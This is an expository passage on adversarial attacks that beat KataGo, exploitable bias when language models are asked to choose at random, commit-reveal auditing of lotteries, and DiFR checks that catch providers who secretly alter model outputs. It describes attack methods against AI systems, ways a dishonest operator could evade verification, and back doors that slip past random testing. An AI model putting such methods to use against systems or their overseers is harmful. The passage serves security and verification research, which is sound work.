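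Searching further helps more than drawing again, but the search still relies on the network's estimates until it reaches the capture. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper search set longer traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the games with 1,600 visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

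The adversary also wins without predicting KataGo accurately. It assumes that KataGo plays straight from its network without searching, which is wrong in all but the first row of the table. Better predictions help it finish some games. Wang and colleagues took five games that the adversary had lost from winning positions, and found that it chose the right move in all five once it simulated enough of KataGo's search. This simulation requires only KataGo's public design, not its seed. In this respect, the strategy resembles an image attack averaged over random transformations.

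### Retrained and redesigned networks

Changing a seed could not remove the flaw, so Wu tried to remove it through further training. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with a ring. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new network that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games with 100,000 visits.

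Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024, revised January 2025). In one defence, they trained an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, because they suspected that the old architecture might be responsible for the misjudged rings. They estimate that the new program, with 32,768 visits, plays at the level of top human players.

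| Network | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
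| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the first attack in the table, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's network receives information about which moves the rule forbids, and giving away the stones would have gained nothing even without the rule.

The nine rounds of training made the network harder to beat. The new adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the network searched more. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports a similar fall for another adversary, from 91.5% to 5%. But the adversary from the last round won 42% of games with far more search, so the low win rates are partly due to weak attacks.

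An operator could also pick a network at random for each game and keep the choice secret. This would give little protection if the networks came from the nine rounds, because Tseng and colleagues found that the last adversary could beat all of them. The vision transformer has a different design but still shared some of the weakness. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. KataGo networks released after May 2024 may be harder to exploit than those in the table.

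### Whether hidden weights would have prevented the defeat

Publishing KataGo's weights made the attack easier. The adversary played about a million training games and repeatedly queried KataGo's network while choosing its moves. It also trained against a series of older networks that the project had released. The operator of a closed program could have refused to play so many games and would not have offered direct access to the network.

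The attack also worked against programs the adversary had never trained on. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It still used KataGo's network to predict their replies. It won few games, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary loses to amateurs.

A human player who learned the strategy from records of the adversary's games did much better, without a computer's help during play. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team whom the project's *Game analysis* describes as a 6 dan expert, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to be almost certain of beating anyone. The strategy also worked against KataGo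 and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits per move.

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are also open source, so the results against Tencent's closed program FineArt are better evidence about secrecy. Wang and colleagues report that other people used the ring strategy to beat FineArt. Tseng and colleagues list another closed program, Golaxy, as vulnerable, and think both closed programs probably have much the same design as the open ones. Attackers can therefore use an open program as a substitute model for a closed one.

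People learned this strategy from an attack on an open program, so the flaw might have stayed hidden longer if every strong Go program had been closed. The flaw would still have existed, and anyone with inside access could have found it. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that beat a proprietary copy of AlphaZero in 65% of games with 800 visits per move.

### What openness contributed

Publication alone did not expose the flaw. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before they did. They found the flaw by training another program to look for weaknesses, which required a copy of KataGo to train against.

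Openness helped others check the result and work on a repair. Wu and others confirmed that the attack worked, and Wu spent hours choosing training positions from the adversary's games, including similar groups with different numbers of liberties. He later added configurations that other Go players had found. The public networks also let Wang and colleagues compare versions from before and after this training. They found that a few parts of the network responded strongly to whether a ring was complete, and that the training had changed those same parts.

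Outsiders could also test the repair with new attacks. The retrained KataGo would have looked safe if they could only have replayed the original adversary's strategy. Husna and Müller (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, used the open program to look for mistakes without training an attacker. They compared its moves with perfect play in endgame puzzles that another program can solve exactly.

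## Language models asked to act at random

KataGo draws each move from probabilities its search produces, and language models pick words in much the same way. An operator could ask a language model for an unpredictable choice, such as a move in a game or the time of an inspection, and rely on the model's built-in randomness. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models usually gave one answer far too often, so an opponent could exploit them without knowing any of the random numbers.

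### How a model draws its next word

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the program running it then uses a random number to select one. Suppose a model is about to name its move in rock-paper-scissors and gives rock a probability of 0.5, paper 0.3 and scissors 0.2. The program draws a number between 0 and 1. It picks rock if the number is below 0.5, paper if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and scissors otherwise. If the number comes from a good generator with a secret seed, nobody can tell in advance which move the program will pick.

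But an opponent with a copy of the model can calculate the three probabilities. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a fifth of the time, and so wins 0.3 per round on average. A better seed would change the individual moves but not this average.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) measured such losses for versions of the language model Llama 3.1. The opponent knew the model's probabilities before each round, but not the move it would draw, and played whatever beat the most likely move. Each version played 500 games of ten rounds. The large base model, trained only to predict text, won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, a net loss of 0.15 per round. The large Instruct model, which Meta had further trained to follow instructions, won 17% and lost 67%, a net loss of 0.50 per round. In some rounds it was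 almost certain to play one particular move. The smaller Instruct model had a net loss of 0.37 per round.

### What temperature changes

The usual way to make a language model more random is to raise its temperature, T. As with KataGo's moves, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. An opponent who always plays paper then wins about 0.15 per round on average instead of 0.3.

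Higher temperatures would flatten the three probabilities further, but they would also make unlikely tokens more probable. If 100,000 other tokens have a combined probability of one in a thousand, their share rises to about 85% at T = 2, and the model mostly produces nonsense. Operators can prevent this by allowing only the most likely tokens, but many don't change the settings. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports erratic and nonsensical answers in a simulation of shoppers at temperatures above 1.8.

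Temperature also can't produce every distribution a designer might want. It doesn't change the order of the probabilities, so if a model is more likely to output heads than tails and the task calls for 40% heads, no temperature will produce that mix. Even when the order is right, the correct temperature depends on the model's initial skew, which varies with the model and the prompt.

### Coins, numbers and quiz answers

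Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When asked for "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 2 of 100 separate calls. Its answers switched from nearly all "0" to nearly all "1" as the stated probability passed 50%. Seven other models behaved the same way. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the maximum, made almost no difference, as would be expected if the model was nearly certain of its answer. If "0" has a probability of 99.99% at temperature 1, it still has about 99% at temperature 2.

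Models show a similar preference when asked for a random number. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that every model asked for a number from 1 to 10 chose 7 most often. Gemini 2.0 chose it in all 100 calls in English at a temperature of 2, but in only 34% of calls in Japanese. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also found that, when asked to toss a coin, some models gave a nearly even split in one language and hardly varied their answers in another. Most of those models did much better with four-digit PINs, so a model's success at one random task is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

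The wording of the prompt also affects how closely a model matches the requested probabilities. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four models to simulate coin tosses, using 101 probabilities of a 1 from 0 to 100% and making 100 calls for each. Llama 3.1 was off by an average of about 25 percentage points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1. The best of four wordings for Llama 3.1, which gave the probabilities of both 0 and 1, halved the error, but the best wording differed between models. Asking for longer reasoning did not reliably help.

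Newer models still have this problem. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. They made 1,000 separate calls for each and compared the answers with the requested distribution. Ten models failed all 15 tests, and the other passed one.

Zhao and colleagues also asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each and to place the correct answer at random among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C 54.6% of the time and at A only 4.5%. A student who knew this could get more than half the questions right by always answering C.

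In the most recent study, *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three models with public weights. None of them reliably followed stated probabilities without a tool for generating random numbers. These are not the companies' most powerful models, but the larger Llama models in West and Potts's tests were no more random than the smaller ones, so size alone may not help.

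Foster also shows that an average can hide the problem. In one version of a matching game, Foster varied the order in which the prompt listed the two actions. The models nearly always took the first one listed, so overall they chose each action about half the time, as they should have. The three commercial models took the first action in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. An opponent who knew the order could predict almost every move.

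### Even frequencies and predictable moves

A model that makes a series of choices can have the right overall frequencies and still be easy to beat. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors it never plays the same move twice in a row and chooses between the other two by a fair toss. Over many rounds, it plays each move a third of the time. But after it plays rock, its next move is always paper or scissors. An opponent who then plays scissors wins half the time and ties the other half, gaining an average of 0.5 per round, compared with 0.3 against the model that played rock too often.

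West and Potts found this kind of dependence when they asked for ten random numbers from 0 to 10 in a single reply. The overall frequencies were much more even than with separate requests. In truly random sequences, the most common outcome is three repeated numbers, and a sequence with no repeats occurs about once in 650. For the versions of Llama with further training, the most common outcome was no repeats. Anyone who sees the first nine numbers of such a sequence can narrow the tenth to two candidates.

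In Yang and Zhang's experiments, the second of two answers seemed to compensate for the first. When the requested probability of "1" was 49%, the first answer was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". The average was close to the target, but in matching pennies an opponent would have won almost every round. Showing a model its earlier choices is therefore a poor remedy. When Foster did this across separate decisions, the models still did not reliably follow the stated probabilities.

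### Writing a random string first

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) of Sakana AI propose a different prompt that tells the model to write a complicated random string and then derive its choice from the whole string. The models often worked out a method themselves, such as adding up the characters' standard numerical codes and taking a remainder. For example, the codes for "k7Q" are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. To choose heads 30% of the time, the model can divide the sum by 10 and choose heads if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Here the remainder is 3, so it chooses tails.

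Adding many characters together reduces the bias of each one. Suppose each code has a 60% chance of being even, independently of the others. The sum of two codes is even 52% of the time, and the sum of three 50.4%. With n characters, the probability is

1/2 + (0.2)ⁿ/2.

Misaki and Akiba proved a general bound of this kind for independent characters. They also proved that a suitable scrambling function works when each character depends on earlier ones, as long as every character remains somewhat unpredictable.

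They tested five models on a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, using ten batches of 100 calls. The table shows how far the frequency of heads was from 30%, in percentage points, averaged over the batches.

| Source of the choice | Direct request | With a random string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7 | 6.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6 | 4.5 |
| o4-mini-high | 28.0 | 13.1 |
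| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2 | 4.3 |
| Ordinary pseudorandom generator | 4.0 | – |

When asked directly, GPT-4o chose tails every time. With the string, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did almost as well as a pseudorandom generator. Such a generator misses the target by a few points in a batch of 100, so these tests could not have detected a bias of one or two points.

The method depends on the model doing the arithmetic correctly and using the whole string. On a harder task with nine options, DeepSeek-R1 did best with strings of about 24 characters. It did worse with longer ones, which Misaki and Akiba attribute to mistakes in the calculation. QwQ-32B had trouble with a fair coin because 947 of its 1,000 strings began with "7" and in 50 replies it used only the first character. Of those 50 strings, 45 began with "7", and the model chose tails for 43 of those 45.

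Misaki and Akiba also had a model play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of ten programs designed to find patterns in an opponent's moves. The programs saw every earlier move, while the model saw none. The model broke roughly even on average with the string, did worse when prompted only to play a game-theoretic mixture, and lost consistently when it could choose freely.

These opponents are useful, but they had only 100 moves to learn from and no copy of the model. An adaptive attacker could run the same model with the same prompt thousands of times beforehand, measure its probabilities and exploit even a small bias. The string must also stay hidden until the opponent has moved, because anyone who reads it can usually work out the choice. The string is only as unpredictable as the sampling that produced it, so anyone who knew the sampling seed could reproduce it.

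### Drawing with outside code

In a third design, the model only outputs the probabilities, and ordinary code makes the draw. The code can use a cryptographic generator, which is enough for near-optimal play in matching pennies if the probabilities are right. The seed never appears in the model's text, and testers can inspect the probabilities and calculate how much a best response would earn.

The experiments come close to this design but don't quite match it. Yang and Zhang mention that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the right frequencies when told to use code, but don't give the data. Foster gave models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 and left the final choice to them. The three commercial models each made 960 decisions with unequal stated probabilities, and chose the less likely action 179, 178 and 168 times. The expected count was 166, and chance alone would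 typically shift the observed count by about 11.

Leaving the last step to the model is still risky. Foster's tool allowed up to four draws per decision, so a model that kept drawing until it got the answer it favoured could turn a 50% chance into 94%. Nothing in the counts suggests that this happened, but having code make a single draw and act on the result would prevent it. Models can also fail to call a tool correctly. In Misaki and Akiba's tests on creative tasks, DeepSeek-R1 often got the tool's name or inputs wrong.

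Xiao and colleagues instead had outside code toss a fair coin and the model decide whether to accept the result. If the model rejects it, the code tosses again. To produce a 1 with probability 30%, the model should accept every 0 and three in seven of the 1s. This method reduced Llama 3.1's average error from about 20 percentage points to 6, across all four wordings. With so few tosses, a perfect generator would have an average error of about 3 points. Some bias remains because the model still has to choose at random which 1s to accept.

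When outside code makes the whole draw, the main weakness is that the model may state the wrong probabilities. In one of Yang and Zhang's games, the model tries to match its opponent's coin. Choosing heads wins or loses $1.50, and choosing tails wins or loses $1. The safe mixture is 40% heads, which gives an average of 0 whatever the opponent does. The models generally worked out the right mixture in their reasoning but didn't follow it, and outside code would fix that failure. But if a model stated 60% heads because heads has the larger prize, it would lose an average of $0.50 per round to an opponent who always played tails.

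Foster's experiments suggest that such errors are common. In one game, a player wins by matching the opponent's action, and matching on "Top" pays up to eight times the basic prize. The player should still choose Top only half the time, because the opponent's prizes haven't changed. At the highest prize, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of replies when they reasoned first, and 96% of people chose it in an earlier experiment. If the basic prize is $10, an opponent who expects this can earn nearly $20 per round, compared with $15 against a player who flips a fair coin. Foster found that most of the models remained exploitable even with access to random numbers.

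A realistic setting can make the probabilities harder to find. Yang and Zhang described a startup choosing between a luxury and an affordable product while a rival tries to match it. The startup earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the rival matches. Choosing luxury with 60% probability guarantees an average of $6 million. In the reply they print, Gemini 2.5 Pro instead tried to predict the rival's choice and picked luxury. A rival who ran the same model and got the same answer could match it and leave the startup with nothing.

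For a game this small, a short program can calculate the probabilities exactly, so a designer doesn't need to get them from the model. A language model is more useful when nobody has written down the payoffs, but then it is also much harder to check whether its probabilities are safe to publish.

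## Checking a secret draw afterwards: the 2011 visa lottery and replayed AI outputs

Opponents must not learn the result of a draw in advance, but once it is over, outsiders may want evidence that it was fair. In 2011, the US State Department had to annul a lottery for immigration visas because its computer program had not chosen the winners at random. Cryptographers can make such a draw checkable without revealing the result early. Checking a language model's output is harder, because the same model can produce different text from the same seed.

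### A lottery program that did not randomize

Each year, the United States offers 50,000 visas to people from countries that have sent few immigrants, and the law requires a strictly random order. The lottery for 2012 received almost 15 million applications for 100,000 places, and each winner could then apply for one of the visas. The program was supposed to number each region's applications roughly in order of arrival, rearrange them at random and take the winners from the top.

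The State Department posted the results on May 1, 2011. Four days later, it shut off access after complaints that almost all the winners had applied on October 5 or 6, 2010, the first two days of a 30-day application period. About 22,000 winners had already seen their results. The State Department's *Important Notice Regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* told them that the results were void because they "did not represent a fair, random selection". It held a new draw and published the results on July 15.

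Some of the original winners sued to keep their places and lost. The D.C. Circuit's appeal judgment, *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), explains that the department's new randomizing program had one significant error: "it didn't randomize". The program picked applications in the order the computer had stored them, so 98% of the winners came from the first two days. The other 2% had applied later, but the database had put their applications into gaps left when earlier applications arrived too fast to store side by side.

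Geisel (2011), the department's deputy inspector general, found in *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* that the responsible office had successfully used a commercial statistics program for years. In November 2010, the office decided to have a contractor write a replacement. The tests checked only whether each region's limit and the total number of winners were correct. One company wrote, tested and ran the program, and the office's independent verification team took no part.

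This error would have been easy to test for. In a random draw with 10,000 winners from a region, the share of winners who applied in the first two days should rarely differ by more than 1.5 percentage points from the share among all the region's applicants.

### Why a plausible result proves little

The error left an obvious pattern, but an operator could help a friend win without leaving one. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that any outcome a random process could have produced looks consistent with its rules. An applicant's average chance of winning was about 1 in 150, so an operator could rerun the lottery until the friend won, which would take about 150 runs on average. The operator could then publish only that result, and it would pass statistical tests.

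Publishing the code would not prevent this. The lottery software apparently got its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could run it again and get the same winners. The department also can't publish the list of applicants, because they may not want others to know they applied. According to Kroll and colleagues, some winners would also benefit from proof that the draw was random, because they risk reprisals from people who suspect the US government of rewarding secret collaborators with visas.

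### Commit, draw and reveal

Kroll and colleagues' solution starts with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It fixes a piece of data without revealing it. One way to make a commitment uses a cryptographic hash function H, a public function that turns any data into a short string. To commit to a secret s, the operator picks a long random string k, the opening key, and publishes

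C = H(k, s).

Nobody can feasibly work out s from C. The operator can later reveal k and s, and anyone can check that they give C. The operator can't feasibly find a different secret that also gives C. The opening key k prevents people from guessing s. Without it, someone who knew that s was a time of day in milliseconds, like the seeds for the online poker shuffle, could compute H for every possible time and see which one matched C.

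A simplified version of their proposal for the visa lottery has five steps:

1. Before anyone applies, the department publishes commitments to its program and to a secret random number s.
2. When applications close, it publishes a commitment to the numbered list of applicants.
3. At a public ceremony, officials draw a second random number b, for example with numbered balls.
4. The program combines the two numbers into a seed, such as H(s, b), and uses a pseudorandom generator to put the applicants in order.
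5. The department announces the winners and opens the commitments. Anyone with the program, the list and the two numbers can repeat the calculation.

The second number is needed because a commitment only stops the department from changing its secret later. If s alone were the seed, the department could work out which positions on the list would win and put its favourites there before committing to the list. Adding the public number keeps the winning positions unknown until the list is fixed.

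The public number would not be enough on its own either, since someone might tamper with the ceremony. Kroll and colleagues mention that a cheat could freeze some of the balls and pick out the cold ones. Even an honest ceremony can be biased, as in the 1969 US draft lottery, which favoured some birth months over others. A seed made from both numbers is unpredictable as long as at least one is random and nobody can choose either after learning the other.

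The same idea lets two people who don't trust each other toss a coin by telephone, a problem Manuel Blum discussed in the early 1980s. The first commits to heads or tails, the second calls heads or tails, and the first opens the commitment. They count a match as heads and a mismatch as tails. If either chose by a fair toss, the result is fair whatever the other did. Without the commitment, the first person could wait for the call and then name whichever side gave the result they wanted.

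An operator who dislikes the result can still refuse to open the commitment. Observers then know that something is wrong but not what, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court or other authority could assume the explanation least favorable to the operator. The authority should not simply order a new draw, because that would give the operator another chance to get the result it wanted.

This procedure alone would not have caught the 2011 error. That program took applications in storage order, so anyone who repeated the calculation with the same stored data would have got the same winners the department announced. Someone also has to check that the program does what the law requires, and Kroll and colleagues include such an audit in their proposal.

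### What early disclosure would give away

The operator can safely open a commitment only once nobody can exploit the information. If the Los Angeles airport police revealed the day's seed in the morning, an attacker could run the public program and find the roads without checkpoints. The seed would be harmless the next day unless it also determined later schedules. To cover a year, the police could commit to 365 separate seeds in advance and open one each evening.

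Some secrets remain sensitive after the draw. A poker site that revealed the seed of each shuffle would reveal the hands that players had folded. An operator who revealed the fixed key of a text watermark would let anyone forge the watermark.

In such cases, the operator can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose someone wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. Someone who can see the colours always answers correctly. A bluffer has a 50% chance of being right each time, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend is then convinced but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

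With a more elaborate proof of this kind, the State Department could show that the announced winners came from the program and list it had committed to, without publishing the list. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same tools to court surveillance orders, which have to stay secret so that suspects don't find out about the investigation. But a proof about a list doesn't show that the people on it exist. Kroll and colleagues warn that an operator could add invented applicants and give their places to anyone. They say that ruling this out takes further methods, which researchers have developed for electronic voting.

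### Why the same seed can give different text

A lottery is easy to replay because a shuffle uses whole numbers, and the same seed always gives the same order. A language model calculates with rounded numbers, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which the computer rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

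Such differences are usually tiny, but they can change a draw. Suppose a model gives rock a probability of 0.50000 and the random number is 0.49999, so the program picks rock. If adding in a different order lowers the probability to 0.49998, the program picks paper with the same random number, and the model then bases every later word on different text.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured the effect at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most likely token and needs no random numbers. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

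Thinking Machines found that a model can generate different text on replay because the server's batch size changes, not because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, as people often assume. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user can neither control nor see.

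The researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved version of one operation. They had done little to optimize the code, so the slowdown could probably be reduced further.

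Exact replay therefore requires the same kind of hardware and the same software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of processors can also change a model's answers, especially when the model reasons at length before answering.

### Checking a text against its seed

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tolerates small differences instead of eliminating them. It aims to let customers check that a company is running the model it advertises. As one reason for concern, the paper cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

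Their method relies on a common way of drawing tokens. The program adds a random number to the model's raw score for each token and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ.

Here ℓᵢ is the raw score of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number computed from the seed. The distribution of gᵢ is chosen so that each token has the highest value with exactly the probability the model assigns it at temperature T.

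A verifier with the same model and seed recalculates these totals for each position in the text. It always continues from the provider's words, so one early difference does not disrupt the rest of the comparison. Suppose the three highest totals are 5.3 for token A, 5.2 for B and 2.1 for C. The discrepancy is 0 if the provider's text has A, 0.1 if it has B and 3.2 if it has C. Rounding could explain a discrepancy of 0.1, but 3.2 is much more suspicious. The verifier averages the discrepancies over many tokens.

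When the provider was honest, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues then tested several kinds of deviation on three models. They measured detection by a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, considering only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. Within 300 tokens, the method scored above 0.999 at detecting 4-bit quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save money. On the two smaller models, the method needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect large deviations, such as a wrong seed, and typically 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a milder loss of precision in the model's stored intermediate results.

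The standard version of the method missed some small deviations. On the largest model, when the honest examples came from several types of hardware, it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated bug that picked one of the two most likely tokens by a coin toss 1% of the time. The verifier could detect both by using the same hardware and software as the provider, or by giving more weight to rare large discrepancies.

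Cheating is much harder when the verifier knows the seed. Without it, a verifier can only check whether the text is about as probable as it should be, and many texts pass that test. Karvonen and colleagues defeated such a check by running a less precise model and adjusting its temperature until the average looked right. Detection fell almost to chance, while the check that used the seed still worked. They also developed a method that compares the model's internal activations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. But this method doesn't check the random draw, so a provider could write any text it liked and then compute the correct activations for it.

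Karvonen and colleagues recommend letting customers set the seed, but a customer who was also an opponent could then predict the output. An operator facing opponents would have to choose the seed itself, commit to it, keep it secret and reveal it later. The verifier also needs the weights, which a public design provides.

More importantly, the method tests many tokens together, not single decisions. If a model's whole answer is "road A" or "road B" and the two totals are close, a mismatch might come from rounding or from an operator who preferred the other road. This is largely avoided if the model only outputs probabilities and ordinary code makes the draw. The operator can record the probabilities before drawing, and anyone can then repeat the draw exactly.

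Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace replay when the weights are secret, but they are still very slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That might be acceptable for a one-token decision, but at that rate a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

### What replay and random testing can miss

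A successful replay shows that the published design produced the output, but not that the design is safe. Someone who replayed KataGo's lost games with the right seeds would find that the program worked exactly as documented even as its rings were captured. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) makes a related objection to Kroll and colleagues, arguing that technical checks on the code can't guarantee an unbiased result because the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code.

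Random testing also misses rare failures. In Carlini and colleagues' example, a million trials had only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion. A 95% chance would require about three billion trials. A million trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about three in a million. A service handling a million ordinary requests a day could still have up to three failures a day.

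These figures apply only if the inputs in use resemble those in the tests, and an opponent chooses inputs that don't. Kroll and colleagues describe back doors, which are hidden changes that make a program misbehave on inputs known only to the attacker. If the trigger is one particular string of 64 bits, a million random tests have about a one-in-18-trillion chance of finding it, but the attacker needs only one attempt. Nobody planted KataGo's weakness with rings, but a trained adversary could trigger it almost as reliably as a back door.

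Reading the code helps, but it isn't reliable either. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used internet software. Anyone could read the code, but the flaw went unnoticed for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding such errors missed it.

For some software, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Researchers have proved properties of entire operating systems this way, although such a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification is right. The code that shuffles a list or draws an action from stated probabilities is short and easy to specify. It is much harder to prove things about a trained network, partly because nobody can specify exactly which images show a banned object or which Go positions are lost.
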